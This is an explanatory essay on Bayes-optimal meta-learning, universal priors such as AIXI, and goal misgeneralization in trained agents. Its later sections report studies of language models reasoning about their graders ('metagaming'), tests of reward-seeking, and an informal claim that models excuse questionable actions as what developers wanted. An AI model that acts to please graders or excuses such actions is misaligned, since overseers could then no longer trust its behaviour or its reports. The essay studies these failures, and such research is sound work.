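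The reply would explain little if the preference for simplicity were left unspecified, since one can often find some prior that fits a network's behaviour after the fact. Wurgaft and colleagues specify the preference and test it with only three fitted constants. Goddard and colleagues do not identify which prior would produce the performance they observed outside the cap. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) reconstructs the posterior implied by a transformer's predictions. On ordinary prompts, that posterior moved from memorising to generalising as the number of tasks grew. When the tasks were drawing balls from 32 different urns, it moved back towards memorising later in training. On a regression prompt unlike those in training, it matched neither the memorising nor the generalising predictor.

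Even if the reply is right, it changes the original argument, which took the prior from the training mixture that developers choose and can inspect. If the prior also depends on the network's size, its preference for simple solutions and the length of training, it does not follow from the optimality theorem, and researchers have to find it by experiment. Developers then cannot treat the list of training tasks as a limit on what the system can do. They also cannot assume that a long list makes the system general, since training on many similar tasks from a narrow cap did not.

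Where large language models fall on this scale is uncertain because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, nobody knows how to divide text into tasks and count them. A model that sees most of its text only a few times may stay in the phase where it mostly generalises. Repeated training on a fixed set of environments could bring a large network closer to the point where it starts memorising again, but these experiments do not test that.

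These experiments also do not test whether a system can work out what it should be trying to achieve. The goal in both training and testing was an accurate forecast, and the only unknown was which linear function or coin produced the data. A policy in an unfamiliar environment may also have to discover what earns reward, and it may stop looking too soon, as with the late machine.

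## Whether a broad enough mixture would cover every situation

If a policy fails in situations that its training mixture left out, developers could try to make the mixture broad enough to cover every situation. Theorists have long studied the extreme case, a mixture of every environment that a computer program could simulate. This mixture gives a strong guarantee for systems that only predict, but a much weaker one for systems that act.

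### A prior over all programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for predicting sequences from any computable source. It uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feeds it random bits from a fair coin. A given program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so each additional bit halves its probability. The prior probability that a sequence begins with x is

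P(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

A short program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s, but printing the results of a million coin flips usually takes a program about as long as the list of results. The prior therefore favours sequences with a simple rule. As observations arrive, Bayes' rule removes the programs that contradict them.

Each source of sequences, such as a coin with a particular bias, is a task M in this mixture. Its prior probability p(M) is roughly 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. We can also write P as an average over sources:

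P(x) = Σ p(M′) · p(x | M′) ≥ p(M) · p(x | M)

The inequality holds because no term in the sum is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as the term for M. Taking negative logarithms gives

−log P(x) ≤ −log p(x | M) + log(1/p(M))

The left side is the Bayesian predictor's total loss on the sequence, and −log p(x | M) is the loss of a predictor that uses the source's true probabilities. The difference is at most log(1/p(M)), or about L bits with base-2 logarithms. Ortega and colleagues gave the same bound for smaller mixtures. Theorists call the inequality behind it dominance.

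If the shortest program for a source is 10 bits longer, its prior probability is about 1,000 times smaller, but the bound on the total excess loss rises by only 10 bits. With 100 extra bits, the probability is about 10³⁰ times smaller and the bound rises by 100 bits. Over 10,000 predictions, that is 0.01 bits per prediction. Over 100 predictions, it is 1 bit per prediction, which is what a predictor of 0s and 1s loses by guessing at random. The guarantee is therefore useful only for longer sequences.

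*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) states the guarantee as a limit on mistakes. If a deterministic N-bit program generates a stream of bits, the predictor makes fewer than N errors and then predicts the stream perfectly. Each error eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, because the predictor chooses the more probable next bit. The correct program always keeps its share of 2^−N, which limits the number of errors.

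### When the predictor is only approximately right

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's calculation exactly, so a trained network can at best approximate it. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that when a predictor's average training loss is η bits above the minimum, its extra prediction error, averaged over the mixture, is at most proportional to η. But for a single source M, the extra error can be as large as η/p(M), up to a constant factor, where p(M) is M's weight in the mixture.

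Their proof uses a sequence whose opening is very rare in the mixture. Suppose the opening has probability 2^−100, and a predictor guesses at random for the next billion symbols whenever it sees that opening. Its average training loss rises by less than 10⁻²⁰ bits, which is too little for any developer to measure. But on the source that always produces this opening, the predictor is useless for a billion steps. An extra 100 bits of program length therefore adds at most 100 bits to an exact predictor's loss, but multiplies an approximate predictor's possible error by about 10³⁰.

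This is a worst case, and a network that generalises well may do much better. But the small penalty for rare sources is guaranteed only for the exact optimum, so a low average loss does not show that a network handles all of them.

### The same mixture for an agent

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea to agents in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. His agent, AIXI, is the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture of all computable environments, each with a weight of about 2^−L. An environment is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about the environment. Like Solomonoff's prior, AIXI is incomputable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that even an unlimited series of finite computations cannot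 approximate it, although such a series can approximate a slightly suboptimal version.

Dominance still applies to AIXI's predictions, but it does not limit lost reward in the same way, because unlike a predictor, an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour correctly, but generally not the rewards of actions it avoids (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*).

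The corresponding bound for an agent comes from Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. Call the gap between the best possible return in an environment and the return a policy gets there its shortfall. Let D be the average shortfall of some other policy over the mixture. The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest average shortfall, so its own average is at most D. Its shortfall in environment M contributes p(M) times that shortfall to the average, and no contribution is negative, which gives

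shortfall in M ≤ D / p(M)

This bound no longer contains the logarithm, so 10 more bits of program length multiply it by about 1,000, and 100 more bits multiply it by 10³⁰. The number of pulls needed can actually differ this much, as the machine that gives nothing on its first pull and 1 point afterwards shows. If that machine makes up 2^−10 of the mixture, the Bayes-optimal player pulls it a second time only when at least 768 pulls remain. If it makes up 2^−100, the player needs about 10³⁰ remaining pulls.

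### When a Bayes-optimal agent does learn

A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward per step approaches the best possible average in every one of them as the number of steps grows. Hutter used the bound to show that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, so is the Bayes-optimal policy for any mixture that gives every environment in the class positive weight. To prove this, he divided the bound by the number of steps. The self-optimising policy's average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero while p(M) stays fixed, so the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall per step must also shrink to zero.

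The condition holds for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the full state and some policy visits every state again and again. In such an environment no mistake is permanent, so a policy can first act at random to learn the rules and then exploit them. For a lifetime of a million steps, Hutter's construction explores for on the order of 10,000 steps, about 1 per cent of the lifetime, and its estimates of the rules are then off by about 1 per cent. These figures leave out constants that depend on the environment.

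When later rewards count for less, the theorem also requires the agent to look further and further ahead as time passes. Discounting by a constant factor γ, which is common in practice, does not meet this requirement.

The class of all computable environments fails the condition because it contains traps. In one environment, going left on the first step brings 1 point per step forever and going right brings nothing forever. In another, the directions are reversed. The agent can't find out which environment it is in before making this irreversible choice, so no policy does well in both. Leike and Hutter note that the self-optimising theorem therefore does not apply to AIXI's full mixture.

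### Agents that stop exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would nevertheless approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. This requires only that the agent's expected future rewards approach the best still available from the situation it has reached, at least on average over time, so an agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap meets the standard automatically.

Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, disproved the conjecture, and his result covers every Bayesian agent that starts with a fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, say the key step was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They find this surprising because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

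An agent can keep earning a steady reward from familiar actions without testing a better option. If it expects to lose more reward by testing that option than the information would bring, and nothing it observes changes that estimate, it will keep choosing the familiar actions. Simchowitz and colleagues' remark that any positive prior probability is enough over a long horizon therefore doesn't hold for all computable environments. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) makes the same claim about AIXI, which Orseau's theorem contradicts.

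Lattimore and Hutter add a limit that applies to any deterministic computable policy, Bayesian or not. An environment can calculate which action the policy will choose, then give no reward for that action and 1 point for any other. The policy gets nothing at every step, although a different policy could easily get the maximum. A trained network with frozen weights and no random choices is such a policy, so it cannot succeed in every computable environment. But this environment's program has to reproduce the network's choices, so for a large network it is likely to be very long and would have negligible weight in a universal mixture.

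### How the weights can prevent exploration

Leike and Hutter show that Bayes-optimal behaviour under a universal prior can depend almost entirely on how the prior weights different environments. They construct a "dogmatic prior", which still gives positive probability to every computable environment.

The game with two machines illustrates the construction, with an unlimited number of pulls and later rewards discounted. Suppose the agent's routine is to pull machine A, which gives 0.6 points each time. The construction adds an environment to a universal mixture and gives it about 99 per cent of the total weight, leaving the original mixture with 1 per cent. The added environment behaves exactly like the original mixture as long as the agent follows the routine, but after the first pull of B it gives no points ever again.

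Pulling A produces the same evidence in both cases, so the agent's 99 per cent probability never changes, even after a million pulls. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent expects a 99 per cent chance of losing everything if it pulls B, so B is worth at most 0.01 points per step on average, while A is worth 0.6. The agent therefore never tries B and never gets the evidence that could correct its belief.

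The same reweighting would do a predictor almost no harm. The original mixture keeps about one hundredth of the weight, so by the dominance bound the total loss rises by at most 6.7 bits.

The construction works for any computable policy from which the agent expects to keep earning more than a small minimum. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that is rewarded for predicting bits and whose policy gets only every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI would keep to this policy and do worse than random guessing. They also prove that for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI earn almost exactly what that policy earns in every environment. We can therefore infer very little about what an agent will do from the fact that it is Bayes-optimal for a mixture that covers everything.

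Leike and Hutter also build a universal prior that makes an agent with a limited lifetime indifferent between all actions. Suppose the agent has two possible actions, and before each step a hidden coin flip determines whether they are swapped. Whatever the agent chooses, each action takes effect with probability 1/2, and past flips don't help predict future ones. Every environment in the prior includes such a swap, so every policy is optimal.

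One may object that nobody would choose these priors. Leike and Hutter agree that the universal machines behind them are unnatural, but point out that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and some reference machine, but we would still have to choose the reference machine.

Ordinary training mixtures could have a milder version of the same effect. If almost every environment ends an episode with no reward when the agent issues a forbidden command, the best policy may avoid that command even in the few environments where it would help. Developers might want such caution for dangerous actions, but they might also get it by accident for harmless ones. As long as the agent avoided a harmless action, its experience after deployment would not correct the caution.

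### Whether an agent should keep exploring

Researchers have designed agents that keep exploring for longer than AIXI. Lattimore and Hutter describe one for some forms of discounting, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as another remedy for too little exploration. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, an agent that is incomputable, like AIXI, but eventually behaves optimally in any computable environment if it looks only a limited distance ahead.

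These agents explore more than is Bayes-optimal, which can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter note that such an agent has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to turn out extremely badly. It may also become "optimal" by entering a trap, where no better action exists. The paper on Inq gives the extreme case of an agent that destroys itself on the first step and gets no reward afterwards, whatever it does.

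An agent that stops exploring because the risk outweighs the expected benefit is still Bayes-optimal. But it may never learn what earns reward in a particular situation, so a mixture that covers every situation does not by itself produce general goal pursuit, even in an ideal agent with unlimited computing power.

### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tested how closely a real network can approach Solomonoff's predictor. They wrote a programming language with seven instructions, called BrainPhoque. They then generated random programs in it and trained networks to predict each program's output one symbol at a time. Each program could run for 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and print up to 256 symbols. The researchers compared five network designs in three sizes, including LSTMs and transformers.

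They proved that, under mild conditions, the mixture remains universal even if the instructions are not equally likely, as long as every finite program has some probability and nothing limits running time or length. Choosing the instructions unevenly produced 137 times as many "interesting" programs. For prediction, the choice of weights adds only a constant to the loss, but the dogmatic prior shows that it can matter a great deal for an agent.

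Nobody can compute the exact optimum for random programs, so the researchers compared the networks with a rough upper limit on the loss, derived from the programs. All the networks did better than this limit, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. The networks' errors increased with the length of the underlying program. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks on a simpler family of sources with a known Bayes-optimal predictor, and the largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched it.

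Grau-Moya and colleagues then tested whether training on random programs helped the networks with other tasks. On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, transformers benefited most, while LSTMs benefited most on the simpler family of sources. They call the transfer remarkable, but they describe the transformers' gain on the algorithmic tasks as a small increase in accuracy, and they measured it against a predictor that guesses uniformly at random. The result suggests that the networks learned some reusable patterns from random programs, but not that they became universal predictors.

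Changing only the sequence length caused failures. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 symbols and tested them on sequences of 1,024. For the simpler family of sources, LSTMs performed best on the longer sequences and transformers failed, although the largest transformer had been optimal at the training length. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that their networks mimic the universality of Solomonoff's predictor.

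These networks only made predictions, but *GREMLIN* (2026) extends the idea to actions by meta-training on randomly generated games, which it builds from neural networks with some deliberate structure. A more useful learning rule emerged in the run it describes, but DQN (deep Q-network), a standard hand-designed algorithm, still did better on most games. The paper leaves open whether a larger training budget would close the gap and how far the improvement would carry over to games designed by people.

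### What the designers let vary

Any actual set of training environments falls well short of "all computable environments". BrainPhoque limits running time and memory, so any source that needs more has zero probability. The number of training samples also limits coverage. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained each network on 64 million sequences, or about 2²⁶. A program with a probability of 2⁻²⁶ would come up about once in the whole run, and one with a probability of 2⁻³⁶ would have about one chance in a thousand of appearing. How the network handles programs too rare to appear depends on its inductive bias, just as it would if the mixture excluded them.

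Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a random program could in principle print a picture of a cow or the works of Shakespeare, but a sampler of random programs would practically never produce either. They see an advantage in training on books, code and conversations, which resemble the tasks people want done because people wrote them. They suggest adjusting the sampler so that its output also resembles those tasks, and combining that output with existing data.

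Li and Teng's results support such deliberate choices. If developers devote a share λ of training to a particular family of tasks, the bound on the predictor's average extra error in that family grows with log(1/λ) and η/λ, however rare the family was before. With a 1 per cent share, these terms are about 6.6 bits and 100η. In a universal mixture that gave the whole family a probability of 2^−100, they would be 100 bits and about 10³⁰ · η. For an approximate predictor, a small amount of targeted training therefore gives a much tighter bound on error in that family than universal coverage does.

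That protection covers only the families of environments the developers thought of. The maze generator that Duan and colleagues used varied the walls and the target's position, but reaching the target always earned a point. More mazes from the same generator would have given the policy more practice at searching, but no practice at finding out whether the target was worth reaching. A generator that also varies the objects, rules and rewards, as some simulated worlds do, covers more situations, but its designers still decide which features can change and how often.

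## What it means to infer and pursue a situation's goal

A policy that doesn't know its task can be uncertain about how the environment works, about what earns reward, or about both. The slot-machine games involve only uncertainty about reward, because every pull works the same way and only the payouts differ. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes the belief as

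b(R, T) = p(R, T | h)

where R is a possible reward function and T is a possible set of rules for how actions change the environment. The policy averages over possible rewards just as it averages over tasks. If delivering a red crate earns 1 point under reward functions with a combined probability of 0.6 and nothing under the others, it is worth 0.6 points.

For a Bayes-optimal policy, "inferring the goal" means narrowing down which reward function in the training mixture applies. The policy can act while more than one is still possible.

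### Visible rewards, goal cues and no reward at all

For example, a robot might work in a room with a red crate and a blue crate. It makes three deliveries per episode, and the crate returns to its place after each delivery. In half of the training tasks, each delivery of the red crate earns 1 point and the blue crate earns nothing. In the other half, only the blue crate earns points. A label on the wall names the rewarded colour correctly in 90 per cent of tasks. The label is a goal cue, meaning anything in the history that indicates what earns reward.

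Suppose the robot sees its reward during the episode and the label shows red. The posterior probability that red is the rewarded colour is 0.9, so it delivers the red crate. If it gets a point, it repeats the delivery. If it gets nothing, the label was misleading and blue is correct, so it switches. This policy averages 0.9 · 3 + 0.1 · 2 = 2.9 points.

Now suppose the training program still scores the deliveries but hides the scores from the robot. The robot's best policy is to follow the label all three times, which earns an average of 2.7 points. In one episode out of ten, it delivers the wrong crate three times, with no feedback to reveal the mistake. It can infer the goal only from how cues and rewards were correlated in training. If the label had been wrong in 90 per cent of the training tasks, the best policy would be to deliver the crate of the other colour.

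After deployment in a warehouse, there may be no scorer and hence no reward to discover. The frozen policy still responds to the history as before, so if it is fully optimised it chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ p(R | h) · E[return under R | h, a]

Here p(R | h) is the share of training episodes with history h in which the scorer used R, so the inferred goal is whatever the training scorer would probably have rewarded given the cues in h. If the warehouse manager uses the label to mark the crate that must stay, the robot delivers that crate anyway. The manager's wishes affect the robot's behaviour only as far as the training scores reflected the wishes of people who gave such cues.

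A policy trained with visible rewards can also fail if its reward input stays at zero after deployment. The robot delivers the red crate, receives no reward and infers that blue is correct. It then delivers the blue crate and again receives no reward. No training task could have produced this history, so the theory does not determine what the robot does next.

Language-model agents often train with only cues to the goal and then work for users without any scorer. Two agents asked to fix a bug could behave identically in training even if one estimates what a grader would accept and the other just tries to fix the bug. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) gives evidence that some models reason about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied OpenAI's o3 and newer models and found that reasoning about how the environment is rewarded, graded or overseen increased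 during some reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. The increase appeared in games as well as in tests of capability and alignment. They call such reasoning about feedback from outside the scenario "metagaming", whether the model is in training, evaluation or deployment.

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* raises the objection that reasoning about a grader is unremarkable, because any capable model weighs hypotheses about the process that produced its input. This fits the Bayesian account, in which the grader is one of the unknowns. But reasoning about a grader does not prove that the model acts to please it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposes to test this by giving models contrasting beliefs about what earns reward. If a model pursues reward, its choices should change with those beliefs.

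### Adapting means, selecting goals and forming new ones

People who say that a trained policy "pursues the goal of any situation" may mean that it adapts how it pursues a fixed goal, that it selects among goals from its training, or that it forms new kinds of goals. Bayes-optimality supports some of these claims more than others.

It supports the claim about means when the environment's rules vary across the training mixture and the goal stays the same. A robot that always has to reach a door benefits from finding out whether the floor is slippery, and it can learn this from its own slipping, without a reward signal. *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a setting like this, where the rules change between tasks and the reward is missing at test time. It lists several earlier methods that also adapt without reward.

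Bayes-optimality also supports the claim that a policy can infer and pursue a situation's goal, as the crate robot does, if the training tasks reward different things and the history helps to tell the tasks apart. But the policy may ignore a goal that was rare in training or stop looking for it too early.

The claim about new goals does not follow. Suppose the warehouse manager wants the crates stacked, which no training task rewarded. A reward function for stacking then has zero prior probability, and if the label shows red, the best response to the training mixture is still to deliver the red crate. However, "deliver the crate from wherever it is" already covers a new crate position if the training program could have generated that position.

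A policy might nevertheless learn a rule that generalises further, such as "repeat whatever has just earned reward". Training on many different reward functions could favour that rule because it is simpler than a long list of goals, much as ridge regression was simpler than remembering every training task. If the manager's system gave points for stacking, the policy could then stack something by accident, see the points and keep stacking. Whether the policy learns this rule would depend on the network's inductive bias, and the rule would not help where the policy cannot see any points.

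Evidence on how language models choose their own goals is limited. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cognitive science task in which participants choose which goals to pursue. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most models kept exploiting one solution or performed surprisingly poorly, and copies of the same model varied little. Molinaro and colleagues caution that the findings still need confirmation in applied settings.

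### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and collects a coin. If the coin lies at the right end of every training level, a policy that pursues the coin and a policy that pursues the right end behave the same way in training and earn the same return. Both are Bayes-optimal for that mixture, so we cannot use the theorem to predict which one training will produce.

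Now suppose the coin is worth 1 point and lies somewhere other than the end of the level in 1 per cent of levels. A policy that always collects the coin averages 1 point, while one that always runs to the end averages at least 0.99, and more if it sometimes hits the moved coins by accident. If it hits 59 per cent of them, it loses about 0.4 per cent of the return. An exactly optimal policy would not always run to the end, but a policy trained to within half a per cent of the optimum could. If every coin were moved in deployment, that policy would miss 41 per cent of them.

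In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network without memory for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels of a game. Reaching a coin earned 10 points, nothing else earned any, and the coin always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent competently pursues a goal that matched the rewarded one in training but differs from it in the new situation.

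In a replication reported in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the changed levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. When Langosco and colleagues made the two goals differ during training by placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin.

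A policy with memory could in principle detect that it has reached the end of the level with the game still running, and turn back. But no training level produced that history, because the episode stopped when the agent touched the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a recurrent network and got the same failure. Their agent scored almost as well when they made the coin invisible. Varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough to make the agent seek it anywhere.

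More variety does not always work so quickly. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese that always lay in the upper right corner, and the agent went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The word "goal" describes the agent's behaviour here, and may not correspond to anything the network stores. In CoinRun, the training algorithm trains a critic, which estimates future reward, alongside the policy. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases instead of staying where the critic's estimate was highest, so the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

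Langosco and colleagues decide whether an agent is pursuing any goal by comparing how probable its path, τ, is under two explanations. The first probability, p_agt(τ), is averaged over agents that each pursue a possible goal. The second, p_dev(τ), is averaged over simple mechanisms that react only to what is in front of them. By their definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average and the agent's reward is low. In a test on artificial paths through a grid, the definition gave a probability of 0.9999 that a direct path to the wrong square came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a largely aimless path. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

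### When a reliable cue overrides the reward

The coin agent received no reward before the episode ended, so it had no chance to learn from it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that did see its reward and still followed the wrong goal. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed with each episode, and it received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner sometimes visited the spheres in the correct order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone.

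Shah and colleagues then introduced a partner that deliberately took a wrong order. The agent kept following the partner despite repeated penalties and did far worse than a random policy, even though its history contained all the information it needed to detect the problem.

In training, the partner had always been right, so the agent had never gained by checking the partner's behavior against the rewards the agent received. If even a small share of training partners had been wrong, a single penalty while following one would have shown that it was wrong, and the Bayes-optimal response would have been to start exploring. If that share had been very small, however, ordinary training would have provided little signal for learning this response. The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners. An agent that can infer each new episode's goal from a trusted cue can thus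 still fail to infer it from reward alone.

Agents can also keep pursuing something that used to be a useful step. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it for opening chests, each of which required a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. In a game from Shah and colleagues, an agent earns points for apples and needs shields against monsters. Monsters were nearly always around in 25-step episodes. An agent trained on these episodes kept collecting shields in longer ones after it had destroyed the monsters, while an agent trained on 100-step episodes did not.

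Language models show a milder version. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed an agent in a grid where a locked door blocked its path. The agent fetched the key and reached its goal every time. But with the door removed, the key still systematically influenced its behaviour.

Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples do not indicate how often it happens in practice. Their definition requires that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, which excludes simple incompetence.

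### Training on the levels with the most regret

Developers who don't know which substitute goal an agent has learned cannot simply add the right levels by hand. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, examine a method that searches for them. Regret in a level θ is the gap between the best possible return there and the policy's return:

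G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

The maximum is over all policies π′. During training, an adversary selects levels where the current policy has high regret. An agent that runs to the end has high regret in levels where the coin lies elsewhere, so it gets more practice on them. This method aims to minimise the largest regret in any level, whereas ordinary training minimises the average regret over a fixed mixture of levels.

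Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result about each method. They scale returns to run from 0 to 1 and let α be the share of training levels in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. If α is no greater than ε, some policy whose average return in training is within ε of the best possible pursues the wrong goal perfectly in deployment. This generalises the calculation for the coin. It shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will produce it.

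Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also has a return within ε of the best possible for every mixture of the available levels. The proof assumes that the policy can see which level it is in. A single policy can then be optimal in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero, and a policy within ε of that minimum loses at most ε in any level.

A policy that has to find out its task usually cannot have zero regret on every task. In the ten-pull game where machine A pays 0.6 points and machine B pays either 1 or nothing, testing B first has a regret of 0.6 if B pays nothing, and never testing it has a regret of 4 if B pays 1. Testing B therefore has the smaller worst-case regret, however rarely B is good. But if B is good in only a tenth of games, the Bayes-optimal policy never tests it. Training on worst-case regret therefore gives up some average return,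 and the resulting policy is no longer guaranteed to be Bayes-optimal, because that guarantee assumes training maximizes average return.

The researchers compared the methods in three maze games, varying α from 0.001 to 10 per cent. In two of the games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1 per cent was enough. When the cheese usually lay in the corner, all the regret-based methods avoided the failure at 1 per cent, and some did so at lower shares. The most flexible method succeeded at every positive share in all three games, but only when it was given the best possible return for each level.

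That value is usually unknown, so the program has to estimate it, for instance from the best return the agent has achieved on the level so far. This estimate is misleading if the agent has never played the level well. In the game with keys and chests, the most flexible method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) is one attempt at better estimates.

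The method also needs levels that reveal the difference. When the original mixture had none, the method worked only if the program could create them by editing existing levels. The reward in those levels must also be correct, but designers are most likely to make mistakes in unusual cases. Worst-case training can find neglected combinations of walls, cheese and keys, but not a goal that the level generator can't express.

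### Which goals carry over to unfamiliar choices

If training doesn't settle which goal an agent should pursue, the agent might behave erratically in new situations. Brown and Young (2026) tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents in mazes that each contained one target, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on a single target and others on two different targets, one after the other, with 3 million steps per target. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes absent from training, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 mazes per pair.

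They checked whether one score per object could explain an agent's choices through

P(A before B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. This makes strong demands on consistency. If an agent prefers A to B 73 per cent of the time and B to C 73 per cent of the time, it should prefer A to C about 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were largely coherent, although training had never asked them to choose between such objects.

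The agents' preferences depended on which features they had learned most easily and on the order of training. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Values learned from the first target persisted after training on the second, even when the targets had nothing in common. If the targets shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the second target's new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

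Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts preferences from the training sequence. It represents each agent by ten numbers, and training on one object raises the predicted value of other objects according to how similar they are to it. Fitted only to agents trained on one target, the model predicted the choices of agents trained on two. But a version that ignored training order did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation. All the agents used the same network design and training algorithm.

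These results weaken the expectation that an agent will merely be clumsy in environments outside its training mixture. The agents extended existing preferences to similar objects, so the results do not show agents forming a new kind of goal. We also cannot infer from them which preferences other systems will have.

### When the cues contradict each other

Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, favouring colour over shape, unlike most of Brown and Young's agents. Colour and shape had always appeared together in training, so the choice came from inductive bias.

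If training includes contradictory cues, the best policy weighs them by how often each was right and accounts for the reward from each action. Suppose a written order is for the red crate but the label shows blue, and in training the order was right in 70 per cent of such conflicts. The robot can deliver the red crate, ask someone, or deliver both crates. A correct delivery earns 1 point. The following table gives the average points for each action as the other scoring terms vary.

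| Terms in training | Deliver red | Ask first | Deliver both | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are free, asking costs 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | Gamble on red |
| A mistake costs 1, asking costs 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −1 | Ask |
| As above, but the scorer accepts both crates for a charge of 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Hedge |
| A mistake costs 5, and nobody answers questions | −0.8 | – | −5 | Do nothing |

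The posterior is the same in every row, but an expected-reward maximiser may gamble, ask, hedge or do nothing, depending on what training rewarded. If training never penalised mistakes, the robot will gamble after deployment too, even if a wrong delivery now has serious consequences. If it can see its reward, it may also deliver one crate to find out whether it is the right one.

A habit of asking questions can misgeneralize as well. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten example arithmetic problems, each with two unknown values that it had to request from the user. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?" It had learned to ask at least one question before answering.

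Shah and colleagues also discuss a more systematic remedy, in which developers would keep many models that all fit the training data and consult a person wherever the models disagree. In the coin game, a model that seeks the coin and one that runs to the end would disagree as soon as the coin moved. But requiring all the models to agree may mean asking the person far too many questions, while averaging the models makes the result depend heavily on the chosen prior.

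Language models may also explain away a conflict between habits from capabilities training and what an aligned assistant should do. A commenter in the online discussion of *Metagaming matters* says that models facing this conflict often interpreted the developers as having wanted the questionable action. The observation is informal, but a policy could learn to do this if training rewarded finishing the task more reliably than noticing the conflict.

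### How hard to pursue a goal

Two policies can pursue the same goal with different intensity, and the intensity also depends on the training rewards. Suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure it has the right crate, and checking the label again would raise this to 99 per cent. With 1 point for a correct delivery and no penalty for a wrong one, the check raises the expected delivery reward by 0.04 points. A Bayes-optimal policy makes the check if the penalty for checking is 0.01 points and skips it if the penalty is 0.05. If there is no penalty for checking, the policy has a reason to check again whenever any doubt remains. After deployment, the robot will check as often as the training penalties justified, whatever burden the checks now place on its user.

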